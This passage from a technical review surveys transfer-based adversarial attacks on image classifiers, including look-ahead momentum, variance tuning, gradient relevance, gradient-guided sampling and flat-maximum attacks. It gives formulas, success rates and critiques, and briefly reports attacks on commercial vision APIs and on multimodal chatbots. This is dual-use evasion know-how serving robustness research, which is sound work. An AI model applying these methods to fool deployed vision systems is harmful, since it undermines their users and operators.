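The look-ahead adds five to seven points against ordinary convolutional networks, about two against transformers, and nothing against adversarially trained networks or other defences. The gain against convolutional networks varies considerably. It was 8.6 points on VGG-16 but 1.5 on Inception v3 in the ResNet-50 test, and one to three points in the figures from Zhang, Yao and Wang in the previous section.

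Nesterov's method is designed to speed up convergence, but the benchmark by Wang and colleagues doesn't establish that this explains NI-FGSM's transferability. Their takeaways include a positive correlation between an optimizer's convergence rate and its transferability, with NI-FGSM as one of three examples. However, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM all fool the surrogate on at least 99.6% of images, so these success rates don't show which converged fastest. I-FGSM also transfers worst of the three, despite its near-perfect success on the surrogate.

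### Looking along the previous gradient

Wang, Lin and colleagues asked whether accumulated momentum is the best direction in which to look ahead. Their alternative, pre-gradient momentum, looks along the most recent gradient only. Writing *d*<sub>t</sub> for the gradient from the previous iteration, the attack computes

$$\tilde x_t = x_t + \alpha \cdot d_t, \qquad d_{t+1} = \nabla_x J(\tilde x_t, y)$$

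and then adds *d*<sub>t+1</sub>, divided by its l1 norm, to the momentum sum as usual. The sum still decides the step, and the cost is still one gradient evaluation per step.

With Inception v3 as the surrogate, pre-gradient momentum averaged a 56.1% success rate on the normally trained networks, eight points more than NI-FGSM and 15 more than MI-FGSM. On the adversarially trained networks, it beat each of them by only about a point. When the attack used four surrogates together, success on the adversarially trained networks rose from 33.0% to 42.5%. These are large improvements for a change that adds no computation, although MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and the pre-gradient version nearly tied in TA-Bench, another benchmark of transfer attacks.

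Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the direction of the look-ahead, arguing that accumulated momentum contains too much history to describe the surroundings of the current image. But their comparison doesn't separate direction from distance. If the code divides by the mean, NI-FGSM's look-ahead gets longer as gradients accumulate, while a single normalised gradient would keep the distance at about one step. Pre-gradient momentum may help simply because it keeps the look-ahead short. The formula makes this harder to judge because it uses *d*<sub>t</sub> without normalising it. Taken literally, the look-ahead would be very short while the surrogate still gave the correct class a high probability, and much longer once the attack had succeeded. Rescaling both look-aheads to the same length would better isolate the effect of direction.

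This attack is called PI-FGSM, a name it shares with an unrelated patch-wise attack. The latter takes enlarged steps and, where a step would push a pixel past the perturbation limit, spreads the excess over the surrounding pixels. In the 2026 benchmark, "PI-FGSM" refers to the patch-wise attack, which averages 64.0% on the convolutional victims. Readers could easily mistake that figure for independent support for pre-gradient momentum.

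### Several points on the same line

EMI-FGSM, from the same 2021 paper, averages the gradients at *N* points along the previous direction, where MI-FGSM uses one gradient:

$$\bar g_{t+1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x_t + c_i \cdot \bar g_t,\; y)$$

The attack then normalises this average and adds it to the momentum sum as usual. The authors used 11 points with coefficients *c*<sub>i</sub> spaced evenly from −7 to 7, that is, −7, −5.6, −4.2 and so on. Ten steps therefore take 110 gradient evaluations, against ten for the other attacks in their comparison. (At the first step there is no previous gradient, so all 11 points are the clean image and a careful implementation could manage with 100.)

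EMI-FGSM averages the gradient over 11 points along a line, with five ahead of the current image, five behind it at matching distances, and one at the image itself. Small, equal moves forward and backward change the gradient in opposite ways, so these changes roughly cancel in the average. NI-FGSM and pre-gradient momentum depend on the change that EMI-FGSM cancels. Despite its origin, EMI-FGSM is therefore better understood as smoothing the gradient than as looking ahead.

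It transfers much better than the single-point attacks. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, it averaged 67.4% on the normally trained victims and 17.0% on the adversarially trained ones, compared with 56.1% and 12.0% for pre-gradient momentum. With four surrogates, it reached 58.0% on the adversarially trained victims. The paper's headline average gain of 11.1 points over NI-FGSM includes the surrogate, where both attacks reached 100%. Without the surrogate, the average gain is 12.9 points.

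In the benchmark with ResNet-50, EMI-FGSM is also well ahead of NI-FGSM on all three target groups, averaging 76.9% on the convolutional victims, 44.4% on the transformers and 40.6% on the defences. None of these comparisons uses matched budgets.

The paper's other experiments help to narrow down the cause:

- **Number of points.** Success rose quickly up to 11 points and only slightly after that. With a single point, the authors describe the attack as equivalent to MI-FGSM.
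- **Range.** Widening the range helped up to about 3 in either direction, made little difference from 4 to 7 and slightly hurt beyond 7.
- **Spacing.** Even spacing, uniform random and Gaussian sampling gave 74.4%, 74.7% and 73.0% on Inception v4. The main experiment reports 72.7% for even spacing with the same settings, so differences of this size mean little.
- **Direction.** Sampling along the accumulated momentum did considerably worse. Sampling in all directions, which the next section takes up, did worse on normally trained victims but slightly better on adversarially trained ones.

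The comparison of directions has the same weakness as before, because there is no reason to think the two attacks sampled equally far from the image. The random samples moved each pixel value by at most one step, 1.6 units, whereas EMI-FGSM used a tuned range. If EMI-FGSM's coefficients count steps along a gradient with a mean absolute value of 1, its outermost points are 11.2 units away on average. The formula specifies neither the unit of the coefficients nor the scale of the gradient, so this distance is uncertain.

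EMI-FGSM also combines well with image transformations. Adding it to the scale-invariance method raised the average success rate from 66.9% to 89.1% on normally trained victim models, and from 26.8% to 36.9% on adversarially trained ones. But if each of the 11 points needs its own five scaled copies, the combination takes 550 gradient evaluations per image, compared with 50 for the scale-invariance method alone.

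A cheaper relative, IE-FGSM, averages just two gradients, one at the current image and one at a point ahead in the direction of the current gradient:

$$\bar g_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\nabla_x J(x_t, y) + \nabla_x J(x_t^{ahead}, y)\big]$$

IE-FGSM is named after the improved Euler method for following a curve when only its slope is known. The method takes a trial step using the slope at the current point, measures the slope at the other end, then goes back and takes the real step using the average of the two. Unlike NI-FGSM, IE-FGSM also uses the gradient at the current image, so it needs two gradient evaluations per step, or 20 in the standard test. Wang and colleagues measured average success rates of 58.0% on the convolutional victims, 30.1% on the transformers and 33.1% on the defences. These are two to five points higher than NI-FGSM's, with twice as many gradient evaluations.

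### Looking several steps ahead

*Looking From the Future* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the look-ahead from one trial step to several. If an attacker knew the best adversarial image in advance, the ideal first step would head straight for it. The method approximates that step by running the attack a few steps ahead, collecting the gradients, then returning to the current image and taking one real step based on all of them. It makes this preliminary run before every step, whereas global momentum initialisation makes a similar run only once, before the attack starts.

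Let *z*<sub>0</sub> = *x*<sub>t</sub>, and let *z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub> and so on be the images along the trial path. Writing *ĝ*(*z*) for the normalised gradient at *z*, the attack computes

$$D_t = \sum_{i=0}^{Q-1} \beta^{\,i+1}\, \hat g(z_i)$$

where *Q* is the number of gradients on the path and β sets how much the distant ones count. The version with momentum, MLFF, normalises *D*<sub>t</sub>, adds it to a running sum and steps in the direction of that sum's sign.

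Ying and colleagues add up the gradients along the trial path rather than the momentum sums, because every momentum sum includes the first gradient. They calculated that with *Q* = 5, adding the momentum sums could give the first gradient up to 11.4 times as much weight as the last, which would defeat the purpose of looking ahead. When they varied β, attack success rose to a peak and then fell, so giving the distant gradients ever more weight doesn't help.

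The multi-order version applies the idea repeatedly. At order two, each trial step is itself the result of a shorter look-ahead. With *Q* = 4, one real step takes up to 16 gradient evaluations, and each further order can multiply that number by four.

The main experiments use order one, with *Q* = 4, β = 1, ε = 16/255 and 16 steps of 1/255. The success rates below are averages over seven victims, calculated from the published figures.

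| Attack | Gradient evaluations per image | Inception v3 surrogate | ViT-B surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 16 | 23.2% | 46.3% |
| MI-FGSM with MLFF | 64 | 27.0% | 46.4% |
| EMI-FGSM | 176 | 44.3% | 69.5% |
| EMI-FGSM with MLFF | 704 | 49.3% | 74.3% |

Quadrupling the computation raised MI-FGSM's success rate by less than four points with one surrogate and by almost nothing with the other, the vision transformer ViT-B, where success fell on three of the seven victims. Ying and colleagues suggest that *Q* = 4 is too small. Longer paths did improve the results, but they required proportionally more computation. EMI-FGSM, which was already computationally heavy, gained about five points with either surrogate.

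The largest gains came in targeted attacks with SIA, which applies a different random transformation to each block of the image. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, MLFF raised SIA's targeted success on Inception-ResNet v2 from 15.9% to 49.3%. It also raised success on the surrogate from 74.5% to 97.0%, so SIA alone had not run long enough to fool the surrogate reliably. These attacks ran for 16 steps, while targeted attacks usually run for 300. Some of the gain probably comes from MLFF computing four times as many gradients in an attack that had far too few, and running SIA for 64 steps might have achieved much of it.

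## Variance tuning and averaging gradients over a neighbourhood

EMI-FGSM averages gradients at points along a single line through the current image. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (Wang and He, 2021) instead samples 20 random points in all directions around the image at each step and uses their gradients to correct the attack's own gradient. This method more than doubled MI-FGSM's average success against adversarially trained victim models, where the Nesterov look-ahead had not improved it. Later sampling attacks choose the points and combine their gradients differently.

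### The correction

Suppose the attack has reached the image *x*<sub>t</sub>. Variance tuning creates *N* neighbours by adding an independent random amount between −*r* and *r* to every pixel value. It computes the gradient at each neighbour, averages these gradients and subtracts the gradient at *x*<sub>t</sub> itself:

$$V(x_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x_t + u_i,\, y) - \nabla_x J(x_t, y), \qquad u_i \sim U[-r, r]^d$$

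Here *d* is the number of pixel values in the image. *V* is an array the size of the image, with positive and negative entries, that measures how the neighbours' mean gradient differs from the image's own. Wang and He call it the gradient variance, but it isn't a statistical variance, which is an average squared deviation from the mean and so can't be negative. *V* would be zero even if the neighbours' gradients varied widely, as long as their mean equalled the image's own gradient.

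VMI-FGSM adds this correction to the gradient at the *next* step, before normalising:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y) + V(x_{t-1})}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y) + V(x_{t-1})\|_1}$$

The rest of the update is the same as in MI-FGSM. The first step has no previous image, so its correction is zero. VNI-FGSM applies the same correction to NI-FGSM.

Wang and He used *N* = 20 and *r* = 1.5ε, which is 24 units when ε is 16. Some neighbours therefore lie outside the perturbation limit. If a pixel is 16 units above its original value, it can be 40 units above in a neighbour. This is allowed because the attack only computes gradients at the neighbours and never outputs them.

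Ten steps of the published algorithm take 210 gradient evaluations, but the last 20 can be skipped because they compute a correction that no later step uses.

### A delayed average

If the attack used the correction immediately, the image's own gradient would cancel:

$$\nabla_x J(x_t, y) + V(x_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x_t + u_i,\, y) = m(x_t)$$

The result, *m*(*x*<sub>t</sub>), is the neighbourhood's mean gradient. The attack would be MI-FGSM with each gradient replaced by an average, and it would not need the gradient at *x*<sub>t</sub>. Wang and colleagues write the formula this way in their 2026 review, with the correction taken at the current image, even though Wang also devised variance tuning. Implementing the review's formula therefore produces a different attack from the original.

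The original adds the previous image's correction, which gives

$$\nabla_x J(x_t, y) + V(x_{t-1}) = m(x_{t-1}) + \big[\nabla_x J(x_t, y) - \nabla_x J(x_{t-1}, y)\big]$$

This is the previous image's neighbourhood mean plus the change in the image's own gradient since then. It has the same form as SVRG (stochastic variance reduced gradient), a model-training method, which Wang and He cite as part of their motivation. SVRG takes the gradient for one training example, subtracts the same example's gradient at an earlier point, and adds the average over all examples at that earlier point. The subtraction removes noise if the example's gradient has changed little since that point. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that gradients from different steps of an attack have almost nothing in common. The bracket above is therefore probably noisier than a single gradient.

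Momentum undoes most of the damage. Set μ = 1 and ignore the normalisation for a moment. Each image's own gradient then enters the running sum once with a plus sign and, one step later, once with a minus sign. Nearly everything cancels, leaving

$$g_{t+1} = m(x_0) + m(x_1) + \dots + m(x_{t-1}) + \nabla_x J(x_t, y)$$

The momentum sum contains the neighbourhood mean from every earlier image, plus the raw gradient from the current image. For a single pixel, suppose the first image's own gradient is 0.9, its neighbours' mean is 0.2 and the second image's own gradient is −0.5. The correction is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. The sum is 0.9 after the first step and 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.3 after the second, which equals the first image's neighbourhood mean plus the second image's own gradient, 0.2 − 0.5.

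With normalisation, the cancellation is only approximate because the attack divides the two copies of each gradient by different numbers. The leftover raw gradient can also have a disproportionate influence, because averaging gradients that point in different directions produces a shorter vector. For example, the mean of 20 equally long gradients at right angles to one another is only 22% as long as each of them.

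VMI-FGSM has only the raw gradient to use at its first step, which may be why it benefits so much from momentum built up at random points beforehand. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, Zhang and colleagues raised its average success rate from 69.5% to 78.1% using random global initialisation, while a single preliminary run reached only 70.6%.

### What averaging does to the loss

The neighbourhood's mean gradient is the gradient of a different function. Define the smoothed loss at *x* as the average loss over the neighbourhood:

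$$J_r(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[J(x + u,\, y)\big], \qquad \nabla J_r(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\nabla J(x + u,\, y)\big]$$

The second equation follows because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. An attack that steps along *m*(*x*) therefore climbs the smoothed loss, apart from sampling error, and so moves towards points whose surroundings also have high loss.

Along one dimension, a loss might have two triangular peaks, one 10 high that falls to zero within 1 unit on either side, and one 8 high that takes 10 units to fall to zero. Averaging over 2 units in each direction reduces the narrow peak to 2.5 and the wide one to 7.2, so the wide peak is much the better point on the smoothed loss.

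A Taylor expansion gives the general form. Near *x*, with *H* for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss,

$$J(x+u) \approx J(x) + u^\top \nabla J(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, u^\top H u$$

Averaging over *u* removes the middle term, because every shift is as likely as its opposite. In the last term, the products of different pixels' shifts also average to zero. Only the squares remain, and a uniform variable on [−*r*, *r*] has a mean square of *r*²/3. So

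$$J_r(x) \approx J(x) + \frac{r^2}{6}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(x)$$

The trace, tr *H*, adds up the curvature along each pixel's own axis. At a smooth peak it is negative, and the sharper the peak, the more negative it is. Smoothing therefore lowers sharp peaks more than flat ones. Taking the gradient of both sides also shows what the correction is when *N* is large:

$$V(x) \approx \frac{r^2}{6}\,\nabla\, \mathrm{tr}\,H(x)$$

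So the "variance" points toward less negative curvature. Adding it to the ordinary gradient steers the attack away from sharp peaks, although the algorithm never measures sharpness.

The expansion is only a guide at the distances these attacks use. With *r* = 1.5ε, the Euclidean distance from the current image to a typical neighbour is 87% of the distance from a clean image to its FGSM image, which is too far to expect a second-order approximation to hold. ResNet and Inception networks also use ReLU units, which make them piecewise linear. Within each piece the cross-entropy loss is convex, so its Hessian never has a negative trace. Peaks can form only at the creases between pieces, where second derivatives don't exist, and the triangular peaks above have creases of this kind. Even for these peaks, the mean gradient is exactly the gradient of the smoothed loss at any radius.

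### The original experiments

Wang and He attacked four surrogates in turn (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-101) and tested the resulting images on the other three and on three adversarially trained networks. They used ε = 16, ten steps and no input transformations. The averages here are calculated from the published figures and exclude results on the surrogate itself.

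| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Normally trained victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 48.7% | 14.8% |
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 70.3% | 35.0% |
| NI-FGSM | 10 | 54.0% | 14.2% |
| VNI-FGSM | 210 | 74.9% | 36.0% |

Variance tuning added about 20 points on both normally and adversarially trained victims, and improved every pairing of surrogate and victim. With variance tuning, the look-ahead still added almost five points on normally trained victims, but only one on adversarially trained ones. When the attacks used all four surrogates together, variance tuning raised the average on adversarially trained victims from 33.0% to 60.4% with MI-FGSM and from 32.5% to 63.4% with NI-FGSM.

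The paper's headline result is a 90.1% average success rate against nine defences, achieved by running VNI-FGSM on four surrogates at once with three input transformations (random resizing and padding, translation and scaled copies). Without variance tuning, the same combination reached 83.5%, and the MI-FGSM version reached 85.1%. Variance tuning thus added 6.6 percentage points to NI-FGSM and 3.8 to MI-FGSM. The abstract wrongly presents 85.1%, the success rate of the best baseline, as the size of the improvement.

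With Inception v3 as the only surrogate and the same transformations, variance tuning made more difference on the nine defences, from 56.5% to 69.6% with MI-FGSM and from 52.8% to 70.0% with NI-FGSM. (The text of the paper gives 66.5% and 67.0% for the tuned attacks, but the individual results average to the higher figures.)

Transformations seem to provide some of the same benefit as neighbourhood sampling. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, variance tuning raised the success rate of plain MI-FGSM on normally trained victims by 26 points, but by only about five once the attack included the three transformations. The transformed attack already succeeded 81% of the time, which left less room for improvement. But transformations also supply gradients from altered copies of the image, so some overlap is plausible. On adversarially trained victims, variance tuning still added 16 points with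 or without the transformations.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues confirms the improvement with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. VMI-FGSM's average success rate is 65.0% on the convolutional victims, 46.7% on the transformers and 40.8% on the defences, about 15, 24 and 9 points higher than MI-FGSM's. The doubled success rate on transformers is notable because the original study tested no transformers.

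VMI-FGSM's sampling in all directions was not clearly better than EMI-FGSM's sampling along a line. In the same benchmark, EMI-FGSM was 12 points ahead of VMI-FGSM on convolutional victims, 2 points behind on transformers and level on the defences. It used about half as many gradient evaluations. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite ranking with VGG-16 as the surrogate, with VMI-FGSM at 69.5% and EMI-FGSM at 65.0%.

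### Gradient relevance and smaller steps

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, objected to the delay in variance tuning. A correction from the previous image, they argued, can't accurately describe how the loss varies around the current one. Their attack, GRA, samples around the current image and mixes two gradients, the image's own, *G*<sub>t</sub>, and the neighbours' mean, *m*<sub>t</sub>:

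$$s_t = \frac{G_t \cdot m_t}{\|G_t\|_2 \, \|m_t\|_2}, \qquad W_t = s_t\, G_t + (1 - s_t)\, m_t$$

The weight *s*<sub>t</sub> is the cosine similarity between the image's own gradient and the mean gradient. If it is 0.2, the mixture *W*<sub>t</sub> takes 20% of the image's own gradient and 80% of the mean. GRA gives the mean more weight when the two disagree, on the grounds that 20 samples are more reliable than one. When they agree, the weights hardly matter because both gradients point the same way. GRA then normalises *W*<sub>t</sub> as usual and adds it to the momentum sum.

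The I-GRA variant compares the image's gradient with each neighbour's separately and averages the 20 resulting mixtures. Its average success rate is within a percentage point of GRA's against both normally and adversarially trained models, so weighting the neighbours individually seems not to help.

GRA also shrinks the step for any pixel whose direction keeps reversing. Each pixel has its own step-size multiplier, which falls by 6% whenever the sign of the pixel's momentum flips and otherwise stays the same. If the sign flips at all nine opportunities in a ten-step attack, the pixel finishes with 57% of the normal step. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that a pixel that keeps reversing is probably close to its best value and that a fixed step makes it jump back and forth over that value.

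They based this on how far pixels moved under five momentum-based attacks, including VMI-FGSM. The average pixel ended 10 to 11 units from its original value, although the limit was 16. With steps of 1.6, that corresponds to about eight steps in one direction and two in the other. They also report that more than half of the signs were still changing at the end of the attack. The two findings are hard to reconcile, because if half of all signs reversed at random at every step, the average pixel would end only about 4 units from where it started. The reversals may also be noise rather than evidence that the pixel has reached its best value, in which case smaller steps would only limit the harm.

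When Zhu and colleagues varied the decay from 50% per flip to none, average success changed by no more than about five points and was highest with a decay of about 6%. Most of GRA's improvement must therefore come from its use of the neighbours.

The improvement is large: on the same four surrogates and six victims per surrogate as the variance-tuning experiments, GRA averaged 84.4% on normally trained victims and 61.0% on adversarially trained ones, compared with 74.9% and 36.0% for VNI-FGSM. Zhu and colleagues evidently copied the variance-tuning figures from the 2021 paper, since they all match to the decimal even though the attacks sample at random. But the benchmark by Wang and colleagues found a similar gap, with GRA at 83.3% on convolutional victims, 63.0% on transformers and 56.6% on defences. In that benchmark GRA fooled the surrogate slightly less often than VMI-FGSM (97.5% against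 99.6%), so its better transfer did not come from a stronger attack on the surrogate.

Zhu and colleagues also attacked two commercial services, Tencent Cloud and Baidu AI Cloud, with 150 adversarial images made using four surrogate models together. GRA succeeded on 68.7% of the images against Tencent and 64.8% against Baidu, compared with 57.3% and 54.0% for VNI-FGSM. Because the sample is small, each rate is uncertain by about four percentage points.

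*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Frequency-Guided Sample Relevance Attack* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced FGSRA, an attack that moved the sampling into frequency space. A frequency transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine texture, each weighted by a coefficient. Changing one coefficient and transforming back alters that pattern across the whole image, whereas independent pixel noise like GRA's spreads evenly over all frequencies. Sampling in frequency space therefore lets an attack control what kind of pattern distinguishes the neighbours from the current image.

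### Gradient-guided sampling

GRA and VMI-FGSM draw their neighbours independently, so the gradient at one has no influence on where the next one lies. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, used each neighbour's gradient to place the next neighbour:

$$\hat x_i = x_t + |p_i| \odot \mathrm{sign}(\tilde g_{i-1}), \qquad \tilde g_i = \nabla_x J(\hat x_i, y)$$

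Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is uniform noise between −*r* and *r*, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Each neighbour is made by moving every pixel of the current image a random distance in the direction that should raise the loss, judging by the previous neighbour's gradient. The first neighbour has no predecessor, so its direction is random. After 20 neighbours, the attack adds up their gradients, normalises the sum and adds it to the momentum. This method, gradient-guided sampling (GGS), uses *r* = 2ε.

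GGS is partly a look-ahead because its neighbours are no longer centred on the current image. With ε = 16, each pixel value shifts by 16 units on average, in a direction chosen to raise the loss. The mean gradient is therefore not the gradient of the smoothed loss at the current image, and the earlier derivation doesn't directly apply.

An ablation with ResNet-50 as the surrogate compared three ways of choosing directions. Random directions gave an average success rate of 63.7% on eight victim models. Following the sum of all gradients computed so far within the step gave 58.8%, and following only the latest gradient gave 79.9%. The two guided versions draw their distances from the same distribution, unlike NI-FGSM and pre-gradient momentum, so the difference in their success rates must come from the direction.

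Niu and colleagues attribute the poor result for accumulated gradients to dependence between the neighbours. Each neighbour inherits the directions of all the earlier ones, including the first random one, so the later neighbours end up close together and yield similar gradients. They measured this similarity and found it high for accumulated guidance and low for GGS.

The ablation also tests variance tuning's delay, because its version with random directions is MI-FGSM with each gradient replaced by the neighbourhood mean. The table compares this version with the main results, averaged over eight victims, excluding the surrogate. PGN is an attack that explicitly searches for flat maxima.

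| Attack | Sampling radius | ResNet-50 surrogate | Inception v3 surrogate | ViT-B surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | none | 28.6% | 33.3% | 43.2% |
| VMI-FGSM | 1.5ε | 48.1% | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Random directions, no delay | presumably 2ε | 63.7% | not reported | not reported |
| GRA | 3.5ε | 70.5% | 56.6% | 68.8% |
| PGN | 3ε | 73.8% | 58.6% | 72.3% |
| GGS | 2ε | 79.9% | 65.4% | 81.3% |

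On this surrogate, plain averaging at the current image beat VMI-FGSM, the attack that made neighbourhood averaging popular, by almost 16 points with the same number of neighbours and one fewer gradient evaluation per step. The radius probably differed too, but Wang and He found that widening it beyond 1.5ε no longer helped VMI-FGSM on normally trained victims, so the radius is unlikely to explain the whole gap. VMI-FGSM's delay and leftover raw gradient look like disadvantages.

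GGS's guided sampling can be combined with other sampling attacks, but the combination doesn't always beat GGS alone. Guided sampling raised GRA's average from 73.4% to 78.7% and PGN's from 76.5% to 83.2% across nine test models, including the surrogate. GGS alone averaged 82.1% on the same models. GRA's weighting and shrinking steps therefore seem to hurt once the sampling is guided, although differences in radius could also contribute.

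GGS's lead also depends on the surrogate and the defence. Over ten runs with different random seeds, GGS beat neighbourhood conditional sampling, another sampling attack, by seven to nine points when the surrogate was ResNet-50 or ViT-B. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, GGS averaged 69.6% and neighbourhood conditional sampling averaged 70.4%. Against DiffPure, the image-cleaning defence, GGS reached 42.1%, below GRA at 46.2% and PGN at 47.0%.

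GGS improved targeted attacks, but they stayed weak. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, GGS produced the target class on the eight victim models 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.5% for PGN and 0.5% for VMI-FGSM. These attacks ran for ten steps instead of the usual 300.

Niu and colleagues also tested adversarial images made on three surrogates together against five multimodal chatbots from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave each chatbot an image and its true label and asked whether the two matched. The average share of correct "yes" answers was 79.2% for clean images, 70.0% with VMI-FGSM, 56.8% with PGN and 47.5% with GGS. The attacks therefore partly transferred to systems very unlike the surrogates.

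### Sampling radius and the number of neighbours

The neighbourhood should be large enough for its gradients to differ from the image's own, but small enough that they still describe the loss near the image. Wang and He varied the radius with Inception v3 as the surrogate and 20 neighbours. Even a radius of 0.2ε, about 3 units, improved transfer substantially. Success peaked at 1.5ε on normally trained victims but was still rising there on adversarially trained ones, so they chose 1.5ε as a compromise.

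The best radius was larger for the later attacks. Among values from 0.5ε to 6.5ε, GRA did best at 3.5ε on all seven test models. Zhu and colleagues credit the relevance weights, which they say let the attack use more distant information without losing strength. For GGS, Niu and colleagues found that success peaked at 2ε on normally trained victims but kept rising beyond that on adversarially trained ones, before declining on all eight victims beyond 3.5ε. The best radius was thus larger for adversarially trained victims than for normally trained ones in both the 2021 and the 2025 experiments.

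In all three studies, the researchers chose the radius based on success against the same victim models used in the main comparison. A real attacker would have to tune the radius on other models and hope it also worked on the victim, so the reported success rates are probably somewhat optimistic.

Averaging over more neighbours reduces sampling error, with diminishing returns. Suppose each neighbour's gradient is the sum of a part they all share and an independent part three times as long. A single gradient then has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the shared part. Averaging five raises it to 0.60, 20 to 0.83 and 50 to 0.92. Going from 20 to 50 adds 30 gradient evaluations per step but raises the similarity less than going from one to five, which adds only four.

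Niu and colleagues compared VMI-FGSM, GRA, PGN and GGS with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and found large improvements for all four up to about 15 neighbours. Beyond that, they report further improvement for GRA, PGN and GGS, but not for VMI-FGSM. Wang and He had also seen VMI-FGSM improve only slowly after 20. A possible reason is that VMI-FGSM takes its variance term from the previous iteration. Extra neighbours make the mean gradients more accurate, but the momentum also contains the current image's raw gradient, which stays just as noisy however many neighbours the attack samples.

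GRA's success rate levelled off at about 20 neighbours on normally trained victims, but was still rising at 50 on adversarially trained ones. GRA also needed far fewer neighbours than variance tuning to reach the same success rate. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and five neighbours, it fooled Inception v4 78.1% of the time and the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 24.8% of the time. The variance-tuning attack VNI-FGSM reached 76.5% and 18.8% with 20 neighbours.

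## Attacks that search for flat maxima

Averaging gradients over a neighbourhood favours flat maxima only indirectly. Since 2022, several attacks have included flatness in the objective, so that an image scores well only if the surrogate's loss is high both at the image and around it.

The idea comes from research on training networks, where sharpness-aware minimization, published by Pierre Foret and colleagues in 2021, looks for weights at which the loss is low and stays low when the weights change a little. This method improves performance on images the network did not see in training. In an attack, the image takes the place of the weights, and an unseen victim model takes the place of the unseen images. Fan, Li and colleagues, in *Transferability Bound Theory*, call it a "prevailing belief" that flatter adversarial images transfer better.

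### Three measures of flatness

The attacks measure flatness in three ways. RAP uses the lowest loss in a box around the image and tries to make it high. GNP and PGN use the gradient norm, ‖∇*J*‖<sub>2</sub>, which is small where the loss changes slowly. Neighbourhood conditional sampling looks for a high mean and a small standard deviation in the loss at sampled neighbours.

The gradient norm is zero at the top of any smooth peak, however sharp, so it indicates flatness only if it is small throughout the neighbourhood. It can also be small in a flat region where the loss is low, so an attack has to combine it with the loss.

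The previous section compared a narrow triangular peak, 10 high and falling to zero within 1 unit, with a wide one, 8 high and falling to zero over 10 units. With a neighbourhood of 2 units in each direction, all three measures favour the wide peak:

| Measure | Narrow peak | Wide peak |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss in the neighbourhood | 0 | 6.4 |
| Gradient norm just beside the top | 10 | 0.8 |
| Mean of the losses | 2.5 | 7.2 |
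| Standard deviation of the losses | 3.2 | 0.5 |

For a very small neighbourhood the measures are closely related. If the loss is linear within *r* of the image and *g* is its gradient, then

$$\min_{\|u\|_\infty \le r} J(x+u, y) = J(x, y) - r\,\|g\|_1, \qquad \mathrm{sd}\big[J(x+u, y)\big] = \frac{r}{\sqrt{3}}\,\|g\|_2$$

where the standard deviation is over random neighbours with every pixel value shifted independently by up to *r*. Both quantities depend only on the size of the gradient, but their magnitudes are very different. On a 299 by 299 image, if the entries of *g* are roughly normally distributed, the drop to the worst neighbour is about 700 times the standard deviation. Random shifts mostly cancel out, whereas the worst neighbour has every pixel shifted in the harmful direction. A neighbourhood can therefore look flat to random samples and still contain a steep drop.

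The measures can also disagree in one dimension. A loss of 8 + 0.1 sin(100*u*) stays within 0.1 of 8, but its slope reaches 10, as steep as the narrow peak. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* that attacks seeking flat losses do end up in "flat-yet-sharp" areas, and propose an attack that uses two orders of information about the loss.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) uses the trace of the Hessian instead. The attack estimates the trace by random sampling and finite differences, whereas variance tuning steers towards a less negative trace without computing it.

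### Reverse adversarial perturbation

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, proposed an attack called RAP that maximizes the loss of the worst neighbour. In this report's notation, the untargeted version is

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\;\; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le r}\; J(x' + n,\, y)$$

Here *n* is the reverse perturbation, a change to the adversarial image that makes the surrogate more likely to classify it correctly. (Qin and colleagues define the loss with the opposite sign, so they write about flat minima.)

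Each iteration has two parts. The inner part starts from *n* = 0 and repeatedly lowers the loss:

$$n \leftarrow n - \alpha_n \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_n J(x_t + n,\, y)\big)$$

The outer part then moves the adversarial image, using the gradient at the weakened copy:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t + n,\, y)\big)\big\}$$

The attack discards *n* after the step and computes a new one at the next iteration. The outer part can also use momentum or image transformations.

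With ε = 16, Qin and colleagues used 400 iterations with a step size of 2. They limited *n* to 12 for untargeted versions of I-FGSM and of an attack that shifts the image sideways, and to 16 in all other cases. The inner step size was also 2, so each iteration had six or eight inner steps.

RAP lagged slightly behind the ordinary attacks in the early iterations. Qin and colleagues suggest that it is wasteful to look for a flat region before the attack has found a region of high loss. Their late-start version therefore runs the ordinary attack first and adds the reverse perturbation from iteration 100. When they varied the starting iteration from 0 to 200, the benefit grew until the start reached about iteration 100 and changed little after that. With eight inner steps, starting late also reduces the computation from 3,600 gradient evaluations per image to about 2,800. The ordinary attack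 uses 400.

#### A problem with the radius

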